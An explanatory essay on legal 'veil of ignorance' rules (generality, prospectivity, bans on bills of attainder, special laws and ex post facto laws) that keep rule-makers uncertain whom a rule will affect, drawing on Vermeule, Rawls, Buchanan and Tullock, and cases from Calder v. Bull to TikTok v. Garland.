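# Legal devices that keep rule-makers uncertain about whom a rule will affect

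## What a veil of ignorance rule is and when it should work

Blind grading is a familiar example of what constitutional lawyers call a veil of ignorance rule. Students put numbers instead of names on their scripts, so an examiner may still have favourites but cannot tell which marks will help them. A blind trust works similarly for an official who regulates the stock market. She hands her shares to a trustee, who buys and sells without telling her, and before long she cannot tell whether a decision that hurts the banks will make or lose her money.

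In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, Adrian Vermeule (2001) defines a veil of ignorance rule, or "veil rule", as one that suppresses self-interested behaviour by leaving decision-makers uncertain about who will gain and who will lose from a decision. The rule doesn't need to make anyone less selfish. A selfish person who cannot tell which option favours her has no selfish reason to pick one over another, so on Vermeule's account she chooses as an impartial person would, picking whatever looks best for everyone affected before anyone knows how things will turn out. This push towards impartial choice is the veil effect. Her stake is what she stands to gain or lose, including the interests of relatives and political allies, because constitutional rules are usually too blunt to treat those interests separately from her own.

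Lawyers have credited several old requirements with a veil effect: that a law apply to a general class of people, that it govern only future events, that it last a long time, or that it take effect only after a delay. Legislators and AI developers now do something that looks similar when they set thresholds, such as an amount of computing power, above which extra duties apply to an AI model. They can set these thresholds before any model has crossed them. Whether that timing makes the rule-makers impartial depends on what makes a veil rule work.

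### Two ways to create the uncertainty

Suppose a decision will affect two people, A and B, differently. The person deciding might know exactly how each will fare but not which of them she is, or she might know that she is A but not whether A or B will do better. Vermeule treats the first kind of uncertainty as a special and rather radical case, since real legislators know who they are. Actual constitutions mostly rely on the second kind. An official with a blind trust, for example, doesn't know which decisions will make her money.

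A decision that will matter mainly to the chooser's descendants falls in between, because she knows her own position but can hardly guess theirs. Delegates to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 made this argument to one another, saying that their descendants would eventually be scattered across every class and region.

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which someone chooses a rule without knowing who she is. Legal Theory Lexicon's *The Veil of Ignorance* (2003), an introduction for law students, applies the method to lawyers' fees. Each side in a lawsuit might pay its own lawyer, the government might pay for everyone, or the loser might pay for both sides. Under a fourth system, a losing defendant pays both lawyers, while a losing plaintiff pays only her own. Someone who did not know whether she would be suing or defending might well object to the fourth system,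 though she would need to know a good deal about its consequences to be sure.

A person who imagines herself behind a veil of ignorance can stop whenever she likes, so the exercise depends on her willingness to do it honestly. A veil rule in law has to work on people who would find out whom a rule will affect if they could, so it must either keep that information from them or make them decide before it exists.

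### From a thought experiment to a rule of law

The idea entered economics as a way of ranking distributions of income. William Vickrey in 1945 and John Harsanyi in 1953 each asked which distribution a person would choose if she knew all the incomes and had an equal chance of landing on any of them. The original statements are tiny: Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, counts one paragraph in Vickrey and two pages in Harsanyi. If there are *n* positions with incomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and *v* measures how much the chooser values each income, she will value the whole distribution at

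(1/*n*) × [*v*(*x*₁) + … + *v*(*x*ₙ)].

This is the average, so the impartial chooser is a kind of utilitarian. Harsanyi later extended the ignorance to tastes. His observer has an equal chance of having each person's tastes as well as their income, and must judge every position by the tastes of whoever occupies it.

Mongin separates two steps in Harsanyi's argument, one from impartiality to ignorance and the other from ignorance to equal odds. Neither is logically compelling, in his view, and the second is especially easy to attack because it rests on the old and much-disputed principle that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. This foundational problem also matters in practice for legislatures, since a party that does not know whether it will win the next election may still have good reason to think it probably will.

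The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, he imagined people agreeing on the basic principles of their society from what he called the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that these people do not know their class, race, gender, talents, or religious and moral convictions. They also do not know their society's history, but they do know general facts of economics, psychology and the other sciences. Rawls meant to fix a fault in earlier social contract theories. In John Locke's theory, the contracting parties know everything about themselves, so those with property can hold out for terms that suit them. On Rawls's reading, most people in Locke's state of nature might rationally agree to a constitution that let only a small class of propertied men vote.

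Rawls's veil hides more than Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everybody wants but not which person she will be. Rawls thought this was too much knowledge, because an unjust society may have shaped what people want. He also rejected the use of probabilities behind the veil, and argued that the parties would follow a "maximin" rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that people behind the veil should maximise expected utility. The worked example below shows how this dispute affects what people will agree to under a veil rule.

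Rawls acknowledged that his original position is hypothetical. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) considered a situation closer to one that real people might be in. They asked what share of a group should have to agree before the group can act. If the share is low, each member will often suffer from decisions that others make without her. If it is high, members will spend a great deal of time and effort haggling. A sensible person picks the share that minimizes the sum of these two burdens.

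Buchanan and Tullock describe a person who is choosing a rule for a long run of future decisions and cannot predict whether she will win or lose any one of them. She therefore has little to gain from a rule that favours a particular class or faction. They compare her to a player settling the rules of a game before play begins. No player knows which rules would help her in a given round, so each does best by looking for rules that would make a good game for the average player.

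They also work out what it would take for this to go wrong. A person would push for a slanted rule only if all of the following held:

- She can predict which issues will come up.
- She can predict how some of them would go under the rule that is best overall.
- She expects to dislike some of those results.
- Some other rule would give her better ones.
- Her gains from that rule outweigh whatever it costs her on every other issue.
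- Everybody else agrees to it.

Buchanan and Tullock concede that the first four will often hold. The fifth requires something close to omniscience. The sixth blocks rules that would benefit identifiable individuals or small groups, because they simply assume that a constitution needs unanimous consent. So part of the restraint in their model comes from ignorance and part from everyone else's veto, which would restrain a selfish person even if she could see the future perfectly.

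Uncertainty and the veto complement each other, because people who cannot tell who will win have less to fight about. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a column on Buchanan's later work with Geoffrey Brennan, says that uncertainty greatly widens the scope for agreement on rules, but leaves open whether the effect is large enough to make unanimity a workable standard.

These arguments concern the choice of a constitution. The same theorists assume that once it is in place, ordinary politics begins. Legislators then know their interests and fight for them, and the constitution restrains them through supermajority requirements, outright prohibitions and rival institutions. Vermeule asks whether a constitution can also place these legislators under the kind of uncertainty that theorists had reserved for its founders.

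Vermeule's aims are more modest than the philosophers'. Real veil rules aim to stop crude self-dealing, such as punishing political enemies for things that were legal when they did them, or voting oneself a salary. Every plausible account of impartiality condemns these, so a drafter does not have to choose between Harsanyi and Rawls before trying to prevent them. When Vermeule calls a clause of the American Constitution a veil rule, he is offering an interpretation of it. He gives reasons to expect a veil effect but does not measure one.

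### Conflict-of-interest rules and the separation of powers

A conflict-of-interest rule might require the official who regulates the stock market to sell her shares and buy no more, so that she is certain her decisions cannot enrich her. Vermeule points out that such a rule pursues the same end as a veil rule by nearly opposite means, since a veil rule works by creating uncertainty about who will benefit.

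Some conflict rules make a person ineligible for a benefit. Members of Congress may not hold executive or judicial office while they keep their seats, so voting to raise a judge's salary does not raise their own pay. Other conflict rules replace the decision-maker. When the Senate tries an impeached president, the Chief Justice presides instead of the vice president, who would become president if the Senate convicted.

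France produced a case of the first kind in 1791. The Constituent Assembly, which was writing a new constitution, was about to settle how citizens would elect the next legislature and what powers it would have. Its members could expect to win seats there, which gave them a reason to make it strong. On 16 May Maximilien Robespierre moved that none of them should be eligible. *Reprise de la discussion sur l’organisation du Corps législatif* (1791), by Robespierre, Cazalès and colleagues, records the debate. Robespierre argued that a judge steps aside from a case in which he has even an indirect interest, and that he could not be less strict with himself when the case concerned whole peoples. He wanted the Assembly to decide on its own exclusion before it took up the legislature's powers, so that members would approach the work as men about to become private citizens again.

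Some members thought the next legislature would need experienced people. Robespierre answered that a free nation of 25 million could surely find 720 others as good. Another deputy, Briois-Beaumetz, asked for a day's delay, and his colleagues shouted for a vote. The Comte de Custine remarked, to applause, that the opponents plainly wanted to be re-elected. The motion passed almost unanimously. The Assembly declined to consider an amendment barring the members of future legislatures in the same way.

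After that vote the deputies' prospects were certain, so Vermeule does not count the decree as a veil rule. The obvious veil rule would have been to fill the new legislature by lot, so that each deputy had some chance of a seat but could not know whether he would get one. The decree removed each deputy's own stake completely, but he might still have had friends who hoped for seats. A lottery among all eligible citizens would have made his friends' prospects as uncertain as his own, but it would also have left the choice of legislators to chance.

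The separation of powers works differently, by dividing a decision among institutions with different interests so that each can block the others. James Madison, in the tenth of the *Federalist* papers, thought it impracticable to give all citizens the same interests, and preferred to leave selfish motives alone and reduce the opportunities for acting on them. A president who vetoes a bill may know exactly whom it would enrich, and may be as self-interested as the legislators who passed it. Vermeule accepts that the separation of powers is the American Constitution's main defence against self-dealing, with veil rules as an occasional supplement.

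### A worked example and four conditions

Simple arithmetic shows when uncertainty should produce agreement. Two parties that care only about expected value face an election, and both must consent for a proposed rule to pass. The rule would let the governing party fill certain public offices. It is worth +6 to whichever party is in power and −4 to the other, compared with 0 for both without it.

Let *p* be the probability that the first party wins. It expects

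6*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 4,

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.4. The second party wins with probability 1 − *p* and expects 6 − 10*p*, which is above zero only if *p* is less than 0.6. They agree, then, only if *p* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At even odds each expects a gain of 1. At *p* = 0.7 the first party expects 3, the second expects −1, and the second refuses. Once the votes are in, the loser faces a certain −4 and refuses whatever the odds used to be.

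The veil also screens out bad rules. If the party in power instead gains 4 and the other loses 6, the first party needs *p* to be above 0.6 and the second needs it to be below 0.4, so no value of *p* satisfies both. In general, if the gain is *g* and the loss is *l*, the parties agree when *p* lies between *l*/(*g* + *l*) and *g*/(*g* + *l*), which is possible only if the gain is larger than the loss.

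This result depends heavily on the assumption that the parties judge the rule by its expected value. A party that follows Rawls's maximin rule compares a worst case of −4 with a certain 0 and rejects the rule unless it is certain to win. Even mild caution can prevent agreement. If each party weighs a loss one and a half times as heavily as a gain, the first will agree only when *p* is above 0.5 and the second only when it is below 0.5, so no value of *p* satisfies both. A veil can therefore lead the parties to reject a rule that would have left them better off on average.

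Four conditions follow from the example and the theory behind it.

1. **The stake is uncertain.** The uncertainty has to be about whether a party will gain or lose. A party that knows a rule will help it, and is unsure only whether the help is worth 2 or 10, is uncertain in a sense, but it will vote for the rule anyway.

2. **The odds are near even.** How near depends on the rule. With a gain of 9 and a loss of 1, the parties would agree at any odds between 0.1 and 0.9. Buchanan and Tullock saw the same limit: their argument has little relevance, they wrote, to a society split into fixed groups of which one is clearly dominant, because members of that group can predict that they will keep winning. They thought that some movement between groups would be enough to keep coalitions from hardening. The example also assumes that both parties agree on what the odds are. If each believes that it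 has a 70 per cent chance of winning, both will expect to profit even from the bad rule with a gain of 4 and a loss of 6 (each expects 1). They will reach agreement, but overconfidence will have produced it.

3. **Everyone whose consent the rule needs decides before the uncertainty lifts.** If one chamber votes before the election and the other afterwards, the later chamber votes with full knowledge of who gains, and a veil over the first chamber counts for little. Consent matters as well as timing. A party with a 70 per cent chance of winning that could pass the rule alone would do so, and would leave its rival with an expected loss.

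4. **Nobody can easily reopen the rule afterwards.** Reopening means changing a rule once it has become clear who gains and who loses from it. Vermeule observes that later decision-makers can overturn an inconvenient decision or shrink it by clever interpretation. An absolute ban on revision would be unwise, because they may have learned something that the original drafters did not know, and outsiders will find it hard to tell an honest revision from an opportunistic one. The trouble starts earlier than that, since the original decision-makers can see it coming. If they expect their opponents to ignore a moderate rule later, they have no reason to be moderate now. Unequal power to reopen is worse still. Take the +6/−4 rule at even odds, and suppose that the first party has friendly judges who will strike the rule down half the time when it hurts that party. The first party now expects 3 −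 1 = 2. The second expects 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and refuses, although neither party has any better idea than before of who will win.

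## Generality: rules that may not name whom they affect

A rule is general when it applies to a class described in general terms, such as "anyone who steals a horse", and not to named or fixed targets, such as "John Smith of Mill Lane". The argument that generality has a veil effect starts with a legislator who wants to hurt an enemy. She may not name him, so she has to describe him, and she cannot be sure that she and her friends will never fit the description. She therefore settles for a milder penalty than she would have picked for her enemy alone. The law professor Richard Epstein, whom Vermeule quotes, wrote in 1983 that "generalizations place people behind the veil of ignorance".

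Every step of this can fail. She may find a description so tight that only her enemy fits it, or she may know perfectly well that her friends fall outside it. Vermeule allows that the risk to her friends may be small in practice, and a little algebra shows why its size matters. Suppose that a penalty of severity *s* is worth *s* to her if it falls on an enemy and costs her *s*² if it falls on a friend, so that harsh penalties frighten her more than in proportion. If the chance of its hitting an enemy is *e* and the chance of its hitting a friend is *f*, she expects

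*es* − *fs*²,

which is greatest when *s* = *e*/(2*f*). If friends and enemies run the same risk, she wants a severity of one half. If her friends run a tenth of the risk, she wants a severity of 5, which is ten times as harsh. If they run none, no penalty is too harsh for her.

A legislator who is certain that the rule will harm a friend (*f* = 1) will also hold back, because she knows that someone on her side will suffer. Generality can therefore restrain her either by leaving her uncertain about whom the rule will affect or by making it harm her friends too, but it is a veil rule only insofar as it works through uncertainty.

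### Three statutes about theft

Vermeule separates generality from prospectivity, the requirement that a rule govern only events that happen after it is made. He imagines three statutes that impose death for theft:

- The first applies to everyone who steals from now on.
- The second applies to everyone who has stolen in the past, when theft carried a lesser penalty or none.
- The third applies to anyone named Vermeule who steals from now on, in a country with one Vermeule and no other law against theft.

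The statute on future thieves is general and prospective, so a legislator who votes for it cannot rule out that her own son will steal something next year.

The statute on past thieves is general, and legislators may have little idea who most of the thieves are. But they only need to know whether they or their allies have already stolen. If none of them have, the burden can only fall on outsiders. People do not always know what their friends have done, but Vermeule thinks this uncertainty provides only a very partial veil of ignorance.

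The statute on future thieves named Vermeule is prospective, so its targets can avoid punishment by not stealing. But it applies to nobody else, so legislators have no selfish reason to make it less harsh. A legislature bound only by prospectivity could therefore impose future burdens on a named person. If laws only had to be general, the legislature could still target people for their past conduct. The same clause of the American Constitution bans both retroactive crimes and the legislative punishment of particular people.

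### Bills of attainder

A bill of attainder was an act of Parliament that sentenced one or more specific people to death and usually prevented their heirs from inheriting. A bill of pains and penalties sentenced specific people to a lesser punishment, such as banishment. Parliament used these bills mostly against people it suspected of trying to overthrow the government. During the American Revolution, all thirteen states passed laws against supporters of the Crown, and many of these laws were attainders. The Constitutional Convention banned the practice unanimously and without debate. The Supreme Court reviewed this history in *United States v. Brown* (1965).

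English politicians knew that measures against a single person could later be used against those who had backed them. When the Lords debated the impeachment of the Earl of Danby, the Earl of Carnarvon reminded them that Raleigh had brought down Essex, Bacon had brought down Raleigh, and Buckingham had brought down Bacon. He continued the chain through three more statesmen, the last of whom Danby himself had brought down. Justice John Paul Stevens quoted the speech three centuries later in a U.S. Supreme Court opinion. Because each attack had a single target, the attacker could think himself safe, and the fate of the previous attacker did not deter him. A general rule would at least have been worded so that it could apply to him too.

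Brown was a longshoreman on the San Francisco docks and had been an open Communist for more than 25 years. To prevent political strikes, Congress had made it a crime for members of the Communist Party, or anyone who had left it within the past five years, to serve on a union's executive board. Brown's union elected him to its board three years in a row, and he received a six-month prison sentence. Prosecutors neither charged nor proved that he had ever proposed a political strike.

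The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down as a bill of attainder. Congress could bar from union office anyone who did certain things or had certain characteristics, but it had to let courts and juries decide who those people were. The government compared the law to a banking statute that barred anyone who worked for a firm selling new securities from also being an officer of a member bank. The Court answered that this double role would tempt anybody, so Congress had not passed judgment on any particular group. Congress could also use a name as shorthand, for instance by barring people with a certain disease from operating dangerous machinery instead of listing the seizures that the disease causes. But the Court held that Communist Party membership was not shorthand for a plan to call political strikes, because members did not all share the same purposes.

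The government also argued that the law aimed to prevent harm, not to punish. The Court replied that prison prevents harm too, and that many of the old attainders had been meant to prevent harm.

The Court based all this on the separation of powers. It reasoned that a legislature is open to public pressure and badly placed to try a particular person, so it should write rules and let judges apply them. This differs from the veil argument, and a law can satisfy one without satisfying the other. In 1961 the Court had upheld a law that required an organization to register if a foreign power controlled it and it worked mainly to advance the world Communist movement. A government board had already found that the Communist Party met this definition. The law survived because it described activities, which the Party could in principle give up, and did not name the Party. Judges saw an important difference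 between the two laws, but a member of Congress deciding how to vote would have been about as sure of the target of one as of the other.

Alexander Hamilton, in a passage the Court quoted, had warned that a legislature able to disfranchise citizens "by general descriptions" might soon confine the vote to a small number of partisans.

Lawyers disagree about how to tell when a law is too specific. On one view, a law is too specific if and only if it defines a closed class, which nobody can enter or leave after the law is made. Vermeule points out that this test would condemn some harmless laws, such as a ban on people with epilepsy operating dangerous machinery without a licence (assuming that nobody acquires or outgrows the condition). It would also have saved the law in *Brown*, because people could still join the Communist Party, and those who left were free of the ban after five years.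 On the rival view, the test is whether the legislature meant to punish the people in the class or had some legitimate reason to regulate them.

Richard Nixon's case shows how much this second view allows. After he resigned the presidency in 1974, he agreed with the government that some of his White House tapes would be destroyed, automatically if he died. Congress passed an act that took custody of his papers and tapes and nobody else's. Nixon sued, and in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him.

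Nixon had argued that Congress should have legislated for presidents in general. The Court replied that this argument had no stopping point, since a law about all presidents could be attacked for leaving out other officials, and any group that disliked a law could say that Congress should have defined a wider class. The Court called Nixon "a legitimate class of one" because libraries already held the papers of every former president from Hoover to Johnson, and only Nixon's were in danger. The same act set up a commission to study rules for the papers of future presidents and other officials.

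The Court then asked whether the act was a punishment. It compared the act with the penalties that legislatures had historically imposed, considered whether the burden reasonably served some other purpose, and searched the record for an intent to punish. Congress had provided for compensation and had wanted to preserve evidence for the Watergate trials, so the Court found no punishment under any of the three tests. Stevens agreed only because Nixon had resigned and accepted a pardon, which put him in a different position from all other presidents. Otherwise, Stevens would not have upheld a law aimed at one former president "at a time when his popularity was at its nadir". Vermeule calls the decision dubious. Members of Congress did not act behind a veil of ignorance, because they knew whose papers they were taking and the custody provisions could not affect a president of their own party.

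Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, states more directly in Article 19(1) that a law restricting a basic right must apply generally and not just to a single case. Even so, a legislature can restrict such rights while knowing everyone whom the restriction will affect. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the German parliament set a fixed shutdown date for each of the country's nuclear power plants. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. It did object to the dates, but on property grounds, because the law failed to ensure that operators could use almost all of the electricity allowances that each plant had held since 2002. A complete list of nuclear plants leaves no uncertainty about whom the law will affect, though it does prevent legislators from sparing a favourite plant altogether.

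### Laws that fit one city

Many American state constitutions restrict "special" laws, which single out particular people, companies or places. State legislatures have often responded by describing a city or county in enough detail to avoid naming it. Florida once banned nudism only in counties with between 36,700 and 38,000 inhabitants, a bracket aimed at Pasco County. According to LexPlug's summary of *State Ex Rel. Cotterill v. Bessenger*, the court struck down the law because it could see no reason why public health and morals should require the ban there but not in slightly larger or smaller counties.

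Other drafters combined two measurements. An Alabama act created police commissions in cities of at least 35,000 people that lay in counties of at least 125,000. Birmingham qualified, but other cities that were large enough did not, because they lay in smaller counties. The Alabama Supreme Court held that this was not a genuine way of classifying cities, in a passage quoted in a later opinion in the Caselaw Access Project. The Minnesota Supreme Court (1952) considered a liquor-licensing law for counties with between 100 and 110 townships. The state had exactly one such county, and the number of townships in a county hardly ever changes.

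Courts have mostly asked whether anyone else could ever join the class a law applies to. A class of cities of a certain size can gain members as cities grow, but it is closed if the law counts only cities that were that size in a particular past census. Better Balance's *State Substantive and Procedural Constraints* (2017), an advocacy group's guide to these rules, describes classes tied to a past census as the most common kind of closed class. In *City of Scottsbluff v. Tiemann*, a court rejected a Nebraska law on municipal courts because its class was closed. The law covered cities of more than 13,000 people in counties of more than 33,000, as counted in 1960, and only two of the state's 22 cities of the first class had met both conditions.

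Geography can also close a class. The Missouri Supreme Court struck down a tourism tax that a city could levy only if its county bordered Arkansas, because no other county could later meet that condition. The court explained that even a very narrow class was acceptable if it rested on open-ended factors. A Better Balance describes another case in which the court accepted that statutes could be general even if they singled out one city in practice.

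Some courts also ask whether the description of the class relates to the law's purpose. *Jensen v. Independent School District No. 17* concerned a 1925 Minnesota act that operated only in Hennepin County. The court accepted that a class could have one member, but required population to bear some natural and reasonable relation to the purpose of the law. According to a Minnesota House of Representatives research note on special legislation, one member may constitute a class, but judges examine a law more closely as the class gets smaller. In a decision published by the Arkansas Judiciary, the court considered a law that let a single city elect its mayor directly. It found no reasonable basis for the distinction because mayors of larger and smaller cities had much the same powers.

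These tests catch clumsy drafting, but the veil argument holds only if legislators cannot tell whether they or their friends will join the affected class while they still care about the law's effects. A class that someone could join is not enough. If a law applies to cities of over 400,000 people, a town of 20,000 could qualify one day, but its representative has no reason to worry about that when she votes.

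Legislators may reopen a general rule when a newcomer is about to fall under it, as happened in Kansas. A Kansas statute gave certain powers to any city above a given population. Only Kansas City qualified, but the state's Supreme Court upheld the statute. In 1931, when Wichita was about to qualify, the legislature raised the threshold to 120,000. The judges in *Carson v. City of Kansas City* wrote that they had been told the change was meant to keep the statute from applying to Wichita. In a 1954 case about municipal bonds, the Kansas Supreme Court found that a proviso written in general words picked out Kansas City "just as definitely as though it had named that city".

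### A law that named TikTok

Congress faces no general ban on special laws. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that identified the assets it covered by the case number of one pending lawsuit. The Court wrote that legislatures usually act through general laws, but that these are "by no means their only legitimate mode of action". *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality*, an essay in a Yale law journal, criticizes the ruling for quickly dismissing the idea that something is wrong with laws about particular parties.

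In 2024 Congress passed an act against applications that foreign adversaries control. *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) describes its two tracks. One named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, and gave them 270 days to separate TikTok's American operations from Chinese control or lose the services that an application needs to operate in the United States. The other covered any company controlled by a foreign adversary that ran a content-sharing application with more than a million monthly users, if the president found that the application was a significant threat to national security and followed a public notice and reporting procedure. Applications mainly for product, business or travel reviews were exempt.

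TikTok argued that the act was a bill of attainder and denied it equal protection. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, accepted that the act was specific but held that it did not punish, because ByteDance could sell TikTok, a sale was not a confiscation, and TikTok could return to the American market whenever a sale went through. On equal protection, it held that Congress could name a company if doing so served an appropriate purpose. Naming TikTok addressed an urgent risk quickly, while the general track would let the president deal with similar risks later.

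TikTok relied on a 1988 case in which the D.C. Circuit had objected to a law that hit one media owner "with the precision of a laser beam". The court answered that the earlier law had only a strained connection to its supposed purpose, while the TikTok law addressed specific dangers that the government had substantiated. It added that Congress need not have included a general track at all.

On 17 January 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court also ruled against TikTok. It held that TikTok's scale and exposure to Chinese control were special characteristics that justified treating it differently. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and it considered only freedom of speech, so the D.C. Circuit's answer to the attainder question stands.

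TikTok had called the general track a sham, arguing that the exemption for review sites was so wide that no other company was ever likely to fall under the track. The D.C. Circuit saw a good-faith attempt to focus on the most dangerous applications. Even if the track was sincere, it left legislators only partly uncertain about whom it would affect. Nobody in Congress could have known in 2024 which applications a future president would designate, but legislators who cared about American firms free of foreign control could be confident that those firms were safe.

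A 2025 law targeted Planned Parenthood without naming it. The law withheld federal Medicaid money for a year from any provider that was a non-profit, mainly offered family planning and related care to underserved communities, performed abortions, and had received more than $800,000 from Medicaid in fiscal year 2023. In *Planned Parenthood Federation of America, Inc. v. Kennedy* (2025), the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, recorded that 37 of Planned Parenthood's 47 members met these conditions, as did two unrelated providers, one in Maine and one in Massachusetts. A failed 2017 bill had used a threshold of $350 million in fiscal year 2014, which Planned Parenthood's members met collectively and no other abortion provider met.

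Because the money condition was based on 2023, a provider that did not meet it that year could not join the class later. A district judge blocked the law, but the First Circuit lifted her orders in December 2025 and held that the attainder claim was unlikely to succeed. The law's general wording did spread the burden to two providers that were not its target, but its supporters favored neither, so this gave them no reason to moderate it.

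### Why the bans reach burdens more than benefits

The attainder clause bars Congress from punishing a person by name but does not stop it from granting her a benefit. If the aim is to stop legislators from using what they know about particular people, the clause seems incomplete. Vermeule raises this objection but thinks it overblown. A person left out of a specific benefit can bring an equal protection claim, and some state bans on special laws cover favours as well as burdens. He also suggests that constitution-makers may have sensibly given priority to preventing selective burdens, which may do more harm because people tend to feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain of the same size.

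His point about equal protection is weaker than his point about losses, because a court will usually accept any rational basis for a benefit. The point about losses explains why a drafter would deal with burdens first, but it doesn't show that favours are harmless. A legislator who can name her friends in a subsidy has the information that a veil rule is supposed to withhold.

Generality also works differently on favours. A ban on naming beneficiaries makes a gift to a friend more expensive, because everyone else who fits the description must receive it too. A legislator willing to give one friendly company $1 million may lose interest if the same terms cover 200 others and the total rises to $201 million. The cost can deter her even if she knows the names of all 201 companies.

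### Generality as a master principle

James Buchanan and Roger Congleton made the most ambitious case for generality in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), which Vermeule describes as an attempt to make generality the master principle of constitutional choice. They wanted constitutions to require equal treatment in taxes and spending as well as in punishment. Their ideal was a flat tax on all income, without exemptions, and equal payments to everyone. They argued that majority rule tempts the coalition in power to exploit everyone else, and that people then waste effort trying to get into the coalition.

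Suppose two halves of a country take turns in power and must decide how to pay for a public service. If both halves pay, each gains 2. If the half in power makes the other pay for everything, it gains 5 and the other loses 4. Without the service, both get 0. Each half will exploit the other when in power, so over two terms each will end up with 5 − 4 = 1. A generality rule forbids making only one half pay. The half in power must then choose between gaining 2 with the service and 0 without it, so it chooses the service, both halves pay, and each ends up with 4 over two terms.

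In this example, the half in power knows who it is and what each option would lead to. It chooses fairly because the rule has removed the unfair choices, so the improvement is not a veil effect.

Uncertainty matters earlier, when the two halves decide whether to adopt the rule. Like the two parties before an election, they will agree only if their chances of holding power are close enough to even. A half that expects to hold power more than two thirds of the time will refuse, because it would average more than 2 per term from exploitation.

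Deciding what counts as equal treatment is harder. A beer tax applies to every beer drinker at the same rate, but wine-drinking legislators can raise it without paying more themselves. A uniform tax on a carefully chosen activity can be as selective as a list of names. A constitution could forbid this only if judges were willing to decide which classes are natural and which are contrived. Judges hesitate to do this because the legislature could always have used a wider class, as the Supreme Court's answer to Nixon shows.

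Writing the principle into a constitution does not make legislators follow it. Population brackets became common in states whose constitutions already restricted special laws, and judges had to strike them down one at a time, usually after a city or a citizen sued. The Kansas constitution already restricted special laws when legislators moved the population line to where Wichita could not reach it.

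## Prospectivity: rules made before the events they govern

A legislator voting on a tax on last year's profits can look up who made them, but if the tax will fall on next year's profits, she has to guess. Vermeule bases the case for prospectivity on this difference, which makes it harder for legislators to match the winners and losers from a proposal with their own friends and enemies. Those enemies can also escape a prospective law by obeying it.

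A prospective rule can tell people what it requires while leaving its makers uncertain about whom it will help. Lawyers usually praise such rules for removing uncertainty. Akhil Amar, a constitutional scholar, recommended settling the rules of presidential succession in advance because uncertainty about who is president is dangerous. Vermeule replies that this confuses the clarity of a rule with its timing. Congress could name a successor with perfect clarity on the day after a president's death, but its members would know whom they were choosing. If Congress made an equally clear rule years earlier, its members would not know who would be in line when a president died.

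### Ex post facto laws and *Calder v. Bull*

The U.S. Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws, meaning laws made "after the fact". The leading case on what this covers began as a family dispute over a will. Justice Clarence Thomas recounts it in a concurring opinion in the Supreme Court case *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026). In 1779 Normand Morison of Connecticut left his property to his wife, Abigail. They then had a son, and Morison died. A probate court rejected the will without telling Abigail, and the son died too. Connecticut had meanwhile changed its inheritance rules, so the property now went to Morison's blood relatives, the Calders. Abigail and her second husband, Caleb Bull, asked the state legislature for help. In 1795 it granted them a new hearing, which they won.

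The Calders argued that the legislature had passed an ex post facto law. They lost. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Calder v. Bull* (1798), Justice Samuel Chase said that the ban covered four kinds of law:

- laws that make a crime of something that was innocent when done
- laws that make a past crime more serious
- laws that increase the punishment for a past crime
- laws that loosen the rules of evidence in order to convict someone of a past crime

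The ex post facto ban did not cover a retroactive pardon or a retroactive law about property. Chase pointed out that the Constitution separately stopped states from impairing contracts, which would have been unnecessary if the ban already protected private rights.

Chase's account of the ban's purpose fits the veil argument well. He traced the ban to Parliament's bills of attainder, and wrote that nearly all their advocates had acted from "ambition, or personal resentment and vindictive malice". The case itself fits the argument badly, because the Connecticut legislators knew which couple would gain from a new hearing and that the Calders would lose, although they left the verdict to the probate court. Justice James Iredell, who also sat in *Calder*, wrote in another case that year that there was little reason to fear legislatures would unjustly transfer property from one person to another.

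### Why the ban covers crimes but not most civil laws

The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that Congress has much more freedom to pass retroactive civil laws than retroactive criminal ones. But if retroactive laws are objectionable because legislators can see whom they are hurting, a retroactive tax should be as suspect as a retroactive criminal law.

Harold Krent's *Should Bouie Be Buoyed?* (1997) explains why retroactive criminal and civil laws are treated differently by looking at who can defend themselves in politics. Convicted criminals are mostly poor, many states bar them from voting, and few groups want them as allies, while legislators win votes by looking tough. Florida, for example, gave prisoners early-release credits in the 1980s to relieve overcrowding, and in 1992 withdrew them from people convicted of certain serious crimes. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1997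 that the state could not withdraw credits from prisoners who had committed their offences before the change. On Krent's argument, a law covering only future offenders would have affected a larger group whose members were hard to identify, and legislators would have had to think harder about the cost of imprisoning them. Companies facing retroactive civil laws have money and political allies, so they need less help from judges.

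Vermeule finds this clever but unconvincing, because the main purpose of the ban is to prevent wholly new retroactive crimes. The people these would catch may have no convictions, so they can vote and lobby like anyone else. Krent concedes in a footnote that such people would have every reason to lobby and somewhat better access than convicts. He adds that legislatures have not criminalized conduct that was innocent at the time, "perhaps not coincidentally". Either the lobbying or the ban itself could explain that record.

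Vermeule's other objection draws on Saul Levmore's *The Case for Retroactive Taxation* (1993), which argues that a legislature is less likely to burden people who can be identified in advance. Suppose a tax will cost each of ten companies $1 million. If it is retroactive, the ten know who they are, and each would spend up to $1 million to stop it. If it will instead fall on ten as yet unknown companies out of a thousand, each has an expected loss of $10,000 and may not bother to hire a lobbyist. The total at stake is $10 million either way, but ten companies with a lot to lose can organize more easily than a thousand with little to lose. A legislator can see whom a retroactive law would hurt, but the victims can see it too and lobby against it, so a ban on retroactive laws may be less necessary than the veil argument suggests.

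Levmore went further and defended the occasional retroactive tax. People can't avoid such a tax by changing what they have already done. *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* summarizes his argument that it could raise a good deal of money without distorting behavior, provided that people don't expect it.

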